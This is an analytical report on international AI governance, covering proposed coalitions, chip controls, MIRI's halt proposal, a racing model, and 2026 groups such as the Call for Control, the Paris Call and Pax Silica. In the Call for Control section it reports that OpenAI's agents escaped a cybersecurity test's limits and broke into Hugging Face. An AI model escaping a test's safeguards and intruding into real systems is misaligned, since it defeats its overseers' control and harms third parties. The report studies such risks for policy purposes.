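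In the basic version, each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade. This allows free-riding, because a country could get its own certificate and keep buying cheap AI products from countries without one. The strong version makes the restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept buying those products would lose its own access to other members' markets. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, but under this rule it would be the default, and governments would need political will to avoid it.

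The strong version would be harder to start and could collapse suddenly. If the United States left, the remaining members would have to ban products made with American AI or lose their certificates. Those that depended most on American AI might leave too, increasing the pressure on the rest. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

The plan makes some allowance for both weak and powerful states. The organisation could monitor companies for a government that lacks its own experts, much as ICAO and several countries helped Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit. Countries with leading AI companies would inspect those companies themselves, so foreign officials would learn fewer of the companies' secrets. These countries might also get reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the IAEA.

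Aviation's safety record is encouraging but doesn't show how much certification contributed. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of that improvement.

Aviation is also easier to police. Officials know which country's airline is asking to land, but they cannot tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. The Montreal Protocol's members dropped their planned ban on goods made with CFCs because of a similar problem. Forest certifiers trace wood through records of each sale, and companies could keep similar records of the AI they use, but inspectors would have trouble checking them. Banning AI services from uncertified countries would be more practical, since few companies offer frontier models.

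Trager and colleagues think World Trade Organization rules would probably permit the restrictions, because the rules have exceptions for safety and national security. Members might have to show that the restrictions reduced the danger and that no reasonable alternative would harm trade less. This would be much easier to show for a ban on a dangerous AI service than for a ban on every product made with it.

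### Chips in exchange for inspections

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries followed them. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that complied. This copies Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Because the agreement restricts sales of chips, it avoids the problem of tracing AI through finished goods.

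The agreement would need active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave most of the electronics trade unaffected, because only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

Belfield proposes building the coalition in four stages. Manufacturers would first give each chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. Sellers would then document every transfer, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips would have built-in security features, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the inspection system only in the last stage. The earlier stages would improve existing export controls even if governments never reached the last one.

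Belfield expects members to cooperate partly because none would want a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with weak rules. But large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions. The agreement could also look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since a few countries would decide who gets a powerful technology.

China would probably be outside at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Unlike the existing controls, Belfield's plan would give China a way to regain access to the chips. But the offer would be worth less to China each year as its own chips improved, and Belfield thinks building these institutions could take years or decades. The IAEA adopted its model agreement for full inspections more than a decade after its founding.

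### A coalition of democracies

Besides getting chips, members of Amodei's coalition would share intelligence and AI-powered defences, help one another deal with job losses and coordinate drug approval so that new treatments arrived sooner. The promise of defence could attract a country that fears a neighbour's AI more than it wants its own.

In return, members would require independent tests of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. Members would also coordinate their chip controls and adopt safeguards against using AI for repression.

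Amodei hopes that every country will eventually join, but also wants the coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments that do not. These aims can conflict. Containing China means denying it chips for as long as possible, which gives it little reason to trust an invitation. The rule against repression would also keep out authoritarian governments that might have accepted safety tests. Amodei has a commercial interest in the chip controls, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

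In the Toda Peace Institute's reply to Amodei, Jordan Ryan argues that such a coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Its inspectors could not see what happened in non-member countries, even if some of the danger arose there. Countries that had no part in writing its rules would also have less reason to respect them. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and cyber defences leave many of them especially exposed.

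Ryan prefers to begin with a UN General Assembly process on verification and to give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Ryan cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of an institution designed for rivals as well as friends.

The treaty's history supports including China early, but it gives less support to starting with the whole UN, because the two superpowers settled the main terms first. Talks open to every country might produce fairer rules, but they would take longer, and inspecting an American or Chinese company would still require its government's consent.

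Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing AI inspections early, but it also suggests that democracies may themselves refuse inspections. Belfield reports that American drug companies lobbied against the draft because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have similar secrets to protect.

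Trager and colleagues suggest a compromise, with minimum standards for the whole world and stricter ones among aligned countries. They expect a smaller club to form faster and share sensitive information more easily, but warn that it could weaken compliance elsewhere. The compromise would work best for dangers that the minimum standards cover, because it would not protect members from an outsider doing what only the stricter standards prohibit.

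### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) takes a much more pessimistic view of the danger, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so new training on that scale would be illegal, although people could keep using existing models.

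The agreement would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many companies and universities that are far from the frontier of AI development. The agreement would also ban some research into better training methods.

Supporters of limits disagree about where to set them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A coalition would have to agree on a threshold before it could tell outsiders what joining required.

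MIRI wants the United States and China as founders because neither can safely stop alone if the other continues. Together they would control the executive council and could press their own partners to join. Abecassis, one of the agreement's authors, compares the arrangement to a defensive alliance of former enemies against a shared threat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less favourable comparison, because the superpowers kept their own nuclear weapons while restraining everyone else, whereas MIRI's agreement would require them to stop building the systems they most want.

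Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If they still moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate to cyberattacks and then seize or disable the holdouts' hardware. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can respond to a dangerous programme. These are poor examples for a plan that may not survive one failure, because North Korea kept its weapons despite severe sanctions and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing. Attacking data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could also start a nuclear war.

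Members would need to be able to leave if an outsider caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries while some less capable states stay outside. One of those states might acquire enough chips to match the agreement's limit and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice.

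MIRI's proposal would make leaving much harder than Finke's would. A departing member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. Finke's easier exit might persuade more governments to sign, but it would also let one successful holdout restart the race.

### What a few outsiders can do to the members

MIRI's team acknowledges that countries outside the agreement would burden its members even if they never came close to superintelligence. Companies in those countries could skip the cost of safety rules and undercut companies inside the agreement. Businesses in undecided countries would then lobby their governments to stay out. A member could also secretly move its prohibited research abroad, and the other members would have to pay for intelligence gathering to catch it. Small countries might find that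 especially hard to afford.

MIRI's team proposes that members ban AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that companies there could not profit from weaker rules. Members would share supervised computing power for approved uses and help poorer countries pay for compliance. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, making it cheaper for small countries to join later. The plan resembles the Montreal Protocol's combination of trade restrictions and aid, except that members would also have to give up the most advanced form of the technology.

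Talented researchers are harder to contain than goods. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of them could greatly help a country that let them continue. The agreement would bar members' citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. Well-paid alternatives might keep many of them at home. But enforcing the ban would mean monitoring what researchers publish and where they travel, which democracies could find hard to accept.

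Progress on training methods could eventually defeat the chip controls. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level that MIRI wants to monitor.

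An isolated country would probably progress more slowly than the historical rate, which reflects the work of a large industry with plenty of chips. But progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The agreement would let its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days unless the council objected. That would help with a discovery members knew about, but not one an outsider kept secret.

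### Why governments might not sign

Good rules may not be enough if governments have little to gain from agreeing to them. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States wants almost nothing from other countries on AI safety, because it can regulate its leading companies by itself. Other governments would hesitate to join a Chinese initiative for fear of losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have too little influence over the United States or China to start an agreement without them.

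Inspections are also politically difficult because they would give outsiders access to information about models that both governments increasingly treat as strategic assets. Better technology can reduce how much inspectors see, but Leicht doubts that this would satisfy governments that deeply distrust each other.

Long negotiations make the problem worse. Negotiators might spend two years on an agreement about misuse, only for their leaders to decide that jobs or military power matters more. Leicht cites the EU's AI Act, which began as technical regulation of products and almost failed once AI became politically important.

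Leicht understates how much the United States needs other countries. It already depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict chipmaking equipment, which gives those governments bargaining power. The United States and China also decided in September 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, which suggests some shared interest. But talking does not require either government to slow down or admit inspectors, so it is weak evidence that they would accept MIRI's terms.

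Leicht recommends preparing narrow agreements that leaders could adopt quickly after a crisis. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, halted an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had less need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran likewise dealt with one danger from one country.

This approach suits dangers that give a survivable warning, such as a serious cyberattack, but it is poorly suited to MIRI's concern, because a treaty that follows the creation of uncontrollable AI may come too late. Crisis agreements can also be fragile, as the Iran nuclear deal was when the United States abandoned it after three years.

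### When the leader in a race would sign

In *Part III* of a study of AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) used a simple model to examine whether two rivals would agree to stop racing. Each chip would have a secure processor that could prove what the chip had computed or block prohibited uses. These controls would make cheating easier to detect, but the leading country would still have to decide whether to sign an agreement.

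An agreement that preserves the existing balance of power is worth 1 to each country. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the probability of catastrophe is d, and a country's chance of winning without one is p, racing is worth:

W × (1 − d) × p

The country signs if it values racing at less than 1. In the paper's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, so a country should sign if its chance of winning is below about 74 percent. A leader with an 80 percent chance would value racing at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and would refuse.

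The table shows what could change that decision. The last two rows extend the model to include a less disastrous defeat and a holdout.

| Situation for a leader with an 80% chance | Value of racing | Value of signing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.08 | 1.00 | Races |
| Risk of catastrophe is 20% | 0.96 | 1.00 | Signs |
| Winning is worth only 1.3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | Signs |
| Rival offers concessions worth 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.10 | Signs |
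| Risk is 20%, but losing is worth 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.00 | Races |
| Risk is 20%, but a holdout creates a 10% risk despite the agreement | 0.96 | 0.90 | Races |

With the other values unchanged, the leader signs once it believes the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 percent. Concessions from the rival could persuade it to sign at a lower risk. The rival has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.27 to it, and it could concede a lot and still prefer the agreement. It might offer trade benefits or accept stricter inspections of its own facilities.

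With a holdout, signing no longer removes the danger. Because that 10 percent risk remains, the leader would sign only if it thought the race carried a risk above 25 percent. A founder may therefore refuse to join until it believes the coalition can bring in or restrain the others, while the others may wait for that founder to join.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than their basic model suggests. A leader far enough ahead might also slow down near the end of the race to make its system safer. Nobody can measure the value of victory or the risk of catastrophe precisely, so the percentages are not predictions. The model more usefully shows that a leader can rationally sign even when it expects to win, if its government takes the danger seriously enough.

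### How AI differs from carbon, uranium and trade

A climate club still helps if some countries stay outside, because every ton of carbon that members avoid emitting reduces warming. Partial membership can also reduce some AI risks. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40 percent, but it falls to 5 percent if nine of them stop.

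That calculation assumes the remaining developer does not become more dangerous when the others stop. If it hires their researchers, takes their customers and keeps working towards the same system, the coalition may only delay the disaster. A single holdout can then undo the coalition's work, which a single country with high emissions cannot do. The climate models are therefore more useful for understanding how penalties can attract AI developers than for estimating how many developers can safely stay outside.

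The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for trained models. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them, much as they can with uranium enrichment equipment. But anyone who obtains a trained model, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can copy it at almost no cost. Running the model also takes far less computing power than training it did.

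A coalition that restricted training would therefore also have to stop members from publishing dangerous models or letting them be stolen. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the RAND research institute. That level would probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Because inspections could leak secrets, Trager and colleagues want governments to inspect their own companies. This protects the technology but requires rivals to trust one another's inspectors.

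The great powers' interests were also more aligned on nuclear weapons and aviation than they are on AI. Trager and colleagues note that the existing nuclear states all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, whereas their interests in AI regulation diverge. But they all have reason to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists, and an agreement to do that would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than a limit on their own frontier models would.

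Trade gives a coalition the least leverage when the holdout is the United States or China. China sought entry to the trading system because existing members controlled markets it wanted. An AI coalition without the United States would have much less to withhold from it, since American companies design most of the advanced chips and make many of the best models. Members could ban American AI services, but their own businesses would then lose access to them. Hagen and Schneider's climate clubs had the same weakness, and American control of AI chips makes it worse. A coalition without China could still deny it chips, but China could offer its own chips to countries that the coalition rejects.

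## Which AI coalitions exist and who has joined

Governments had formed several coalitions on AI by the end of 2026. None of them inspects data centres or taxes imports from non-members, although the proposals for a growing coalition include both measures. Most let a government join by signing a statement. Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned mainly with chips and minerals, has grown quickly but requires little of its members on safety.

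The table counts countries only, although the European Union also belongs to several of these groups.

| Coalition | First count | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summits | More than 60, February 2023 | About 35, February 2026 | Declined in 2026 | Declined in 2024 and 2026 |
| General AI summits | 28, November 2023 | More than 80, February 2026 | Declined in 2025 | Did not sign in 2024 |
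| Council of Europe AI convention | 9, September 2024 | At least 13, end of 2025 | Signed | Outside |
| Network of AI institutes | 9, November 2024 | 9, December 2025 | Member | Outside |
| Pax Silica | 9, December 2025 | 24, June 2026 | Founder | Outside |
| Call for Control | 20, 21 September 2026 | 26, 25 September 2026 | Outside | Outside |
| Paris Call | 6, 9 November 2026 | 6 or 9, 10 November 2026 | Outside | Outside |

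### Declarations at summits

The first large declaration on frontier AI came from a British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government, the countries that endorsed it agreed that misusing advanced AI or losing control of it could pose substantial risks. The United States and China both signed. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement recognising that frontier AI could help terrorists and other groups make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's list of signers includes the United States but not China.

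The United States and China reversed their positions in Paris in February 2025. China was among about 60 signers of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both signed a declaration along with dozens of other countries, but it was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its measures were voluntary.

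The summits therefore gained signers partly by moving away from the dangers discussed at the first one. Each summit also produces a new text, so a government that dislikes the direction can skip the next one without formally leaving anything.

A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. China did not endorse the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries go ahead. The 2026 text, though not binding, was also more concrete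 than the earlier ones, which may have deterred some governments.

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only binding treaty in the table. Its AI convention requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. For private companies, a government can apply the convention's duties directly or take other suitable measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It sets no limits on how capable a model may be.

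The EU and nine countries, including Britain, Israel and the United States, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened in September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025. But a country takes on the convention's duties only by ratifying it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it had not done so by the end of 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the Trump administration's dislike of international AI rules makes American ratification unlikely.

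The delay also limits who can join. A country that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations, such as China or India, cannot join until the treaty is in force and every existing party has agreed to invite it.

### A network that compares tests

Several governments have institutes that test frontier models. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they agreed to form a network to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor incidents, according to the UK government. Nine countries and the EU belonged when it first met that November, and the membership was the same a year later. Members can learn from one another's methods, a modest club benefit. China set up its own counterpart in 2025 but did not join the network.

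The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, as did the network, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Unlike the Paris summit, the network kept US support after President Trump returned to office, probably because comparing ways to measure a model does not commit anyone to restricting it.

### The Call for Control

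In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, during the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal. Its text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real systems.

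The signers want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

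Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so the group extended beyond rich democracies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. By 25 September there were 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had still not signed.

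None of the 26 signers took on a legal duty. Each could introduce a law on mandatory testing or do nothing. The most capable models come from companies in the United States and China, so most signers have no leading developer to regulate and gave up very little by signing.

Norway has at least continued to work on the subject. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the country will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. This could lead to common positions among neighbouring governments, several of which supported the appeal.

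### The Paris Call

Companies as well as governments joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers for the discussions on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but Google and Meta did not sign. The United States and China did not sign either, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

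The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to disclosing what their models can do and the risks they know about. Developers must also have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training or internal use. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. Signers agree to publish their test results in a common format, except for sensitive findings, and see value in a shared way of classifying serious incidents.

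Bringing in the companies seems to have weakened the declaration somewhat. The September appeal called for mandatory tests and independent evaluation. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. A company that already invites outside testers may not need to change anything. The shutdown commitment goes further than the September text because it covers unreleased models. But the declaration has no deadlines, penalties or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power.

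Official lists differ on which countries signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and says the declaration remains open to others. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan. Stanciuc still counted six countries that evening. The three additions could be late endorsements or a mistake.

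Britain's position matters most, because it has one of the strongest AI testing institutes and did not support the September appeal at first. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that London wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That makes a British signature plausible but does not confirm it.

All six countries on the Canadian list had already backed the Call for Control, so going by that list, the Paris Call added companies but no new governments. Germany, Spain and Australia supported the September appeal but are on neither Paris list.

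### Pax Silica

The US State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington in December 2025. The group covers the AI supply chain, from mines and chip factories to power and shipping. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founding members: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Not all nine signed at the summit. Taiwan had only guest status, despite its chip factories, and so did the EU and Canada.

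India and the Philippines joined Pax Silica in February 2026. In June, ten more countries signed at a second summit, and The National (2026) put the membership at 24. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June to help secure chip supplies and create opportunities for European businesses.

The United States has looked for Pax Silica members that can contribute to the supply chain. When Norway joined, the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, pointed to its minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. The Philippines has nickel and copper, and let the State Department use land for a manufacturing hub. Semafor's *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* reports both examples and notes that the group's declaration is not binding. Members hope for investment and more reliable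 supplies. Helberg has announced a "Pax Pass" for members that ship valuable AI products through Panama, which would be a club benefit if it makes shipping faster or cheaper.

Pax Silica members do not have to test their models or accept inspections. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration in June committing them to policies that favour growth over strict AI regulation. Joining Pax Silica could therefore make it a little harder for a government to support the mandatory tests in the Call for Control.

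Some members went further in mid-November and signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI technology and supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten signers. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, names nine of them: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week.

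The signers promised to do more to protect AI technology that would give a hostile country a military or intelligence advantage if obtained by theft or other illegal means. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), they will set up five working groups, and the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. If the working groups agreed on a list of technologies and shared notices of refused sales, the pact would start to resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That could make American chip controls harder to evade, but it would not make AI models safer.

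### Whether any holdout has moved

The clearest case of a holdout changing its mind is the United States, which joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in May 2020. It had been the last G7 country to stay out, because officials worried that the partnership would slow innovation. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. Members had not threatened the United States with any penalty. It joined largely because of China, a rival outside the group, and the partnership was based on principles that the United States had already accepted at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

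Among the coalitions of 2026, France is the best candidate for a holdout that was drawn in. It was missing when Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* described its absence as particularly visible, since Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had all signed. The article cautioned that not signing was different from opposing the idea, and the French minister for AI had not commented. France joined on 23 September, two days after the launch. Embarrassment may have played a part, but the UN Security Council also met to discuss AI that day, so the French government may have been waiting for a better occasion. In any case, joining did not require France to accept a rule that it would otherwise have rejected.

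India's decision to join Pax Silica was a bigger political change. India was not on the December summit's list of founders, and it has long refused to join clubs whose rules it considers unfair. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes India's signature as another sign that the two countries were repairing relations after a turbulent year. Earlier that month, Washington had agreed to lower its tariffs on Indian goods. Access to the American market may therefore have helped persuade India, though the tariffs were not a penalty for staying out of Pax Silica. India also gained a place in a supply chain it wanted to join, on terms much less demanding than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

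The companies that signed in Paris are poor evidence that the declaration attracts new participants, because Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already signed the Seoul commitments. Google had too, so its absence from the Paris list does not mean that it rejects safety commitments in general. A better test will be whether a company that stayed out joins later, or whether a signer shuts down or delays a model because of what it promised, but after a month it is too soon to expect either.

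None of these cases is fully an example of a club drawing in a holdout. The Emirati company G42 came closer by accepting American security conditions, but it made its deals with Microsoft and the US government before Pax Silica existed.

### Whether rival blocs are forming

In July 2025, five months before the first Pax Silica summit, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. China emphasises sharing technology and skills with developing countries and wants each government to remain free to choose its own policies. This could appeal to poor countries that have no chip factories or rare minerals to offer Pax Silica. The organisation is less likely to restrain Chinese developers, because the proposal does not centre on limits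 for frontier AI.

The two sides are competing for partners, but they have not yet produced rules that force countries to choose between them. A government could attend meetings in Shanghai, belong to Pax Silica and sign the Call for Control without breaking any enforceable promise. Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to both Pax Silica and the Call for Control. In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI.

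Choosing a coalition would become harder if membership affected access to chips. The American rule of November 2026 threatens countries that let Chinese companies evade the chip controls, and the San Francisco working groups could encourage other governments to adopt similar measures. China could respond by offering its own chips or rare earths to countries that stay out of the American pact. A country that depended on both powers would then have to choose between them, which Asian trade agreements have so far not required of their members.

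Members of the American-led group also disagree about regulation. The EU's AI Act is binding, whereas the June declaration favours lighter rules. Because the declaration is not binding, European governments can support the supply-chain pact and keep the Act. The conflict would become serious only if Washington made lighter regulation a condition for buying chips.

The United States and China, the two largest holdouts from the Call for Control and the Paris Call, are talking directly. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after the San Francisco Declaration, so the United States was organising its partners against Chinese influence and negotiating with China in the same week. The talks have not produced rules for frontier AI, and if they do, the coalitions of smaller countries may have contributed little.

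### The United Nations alternative

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. This would give China and countries without AI companies a say from the beginning, as would the UN process that Ryan prefers to a coalition of democracies.

The UN already has two bodies to build on, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, both of which the General Assembly created in August 2025. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's 40 proposed members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American opposition did not stop the panel, because it can assess evidence but cannot make rules. That opposition would do much more damage to a framework with independent oversight, because inspectors would need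 access to American companies.

Supporters of the Call for Control want UN members to consider a new international institution, so they do not see their coalition as an alternative to the UN. Their 26 governments could prepare a draft and find votes for it, but they would still need the consent of the United States and China. So far they have not persuaded either country to sign even a statement that imposes no penalties.
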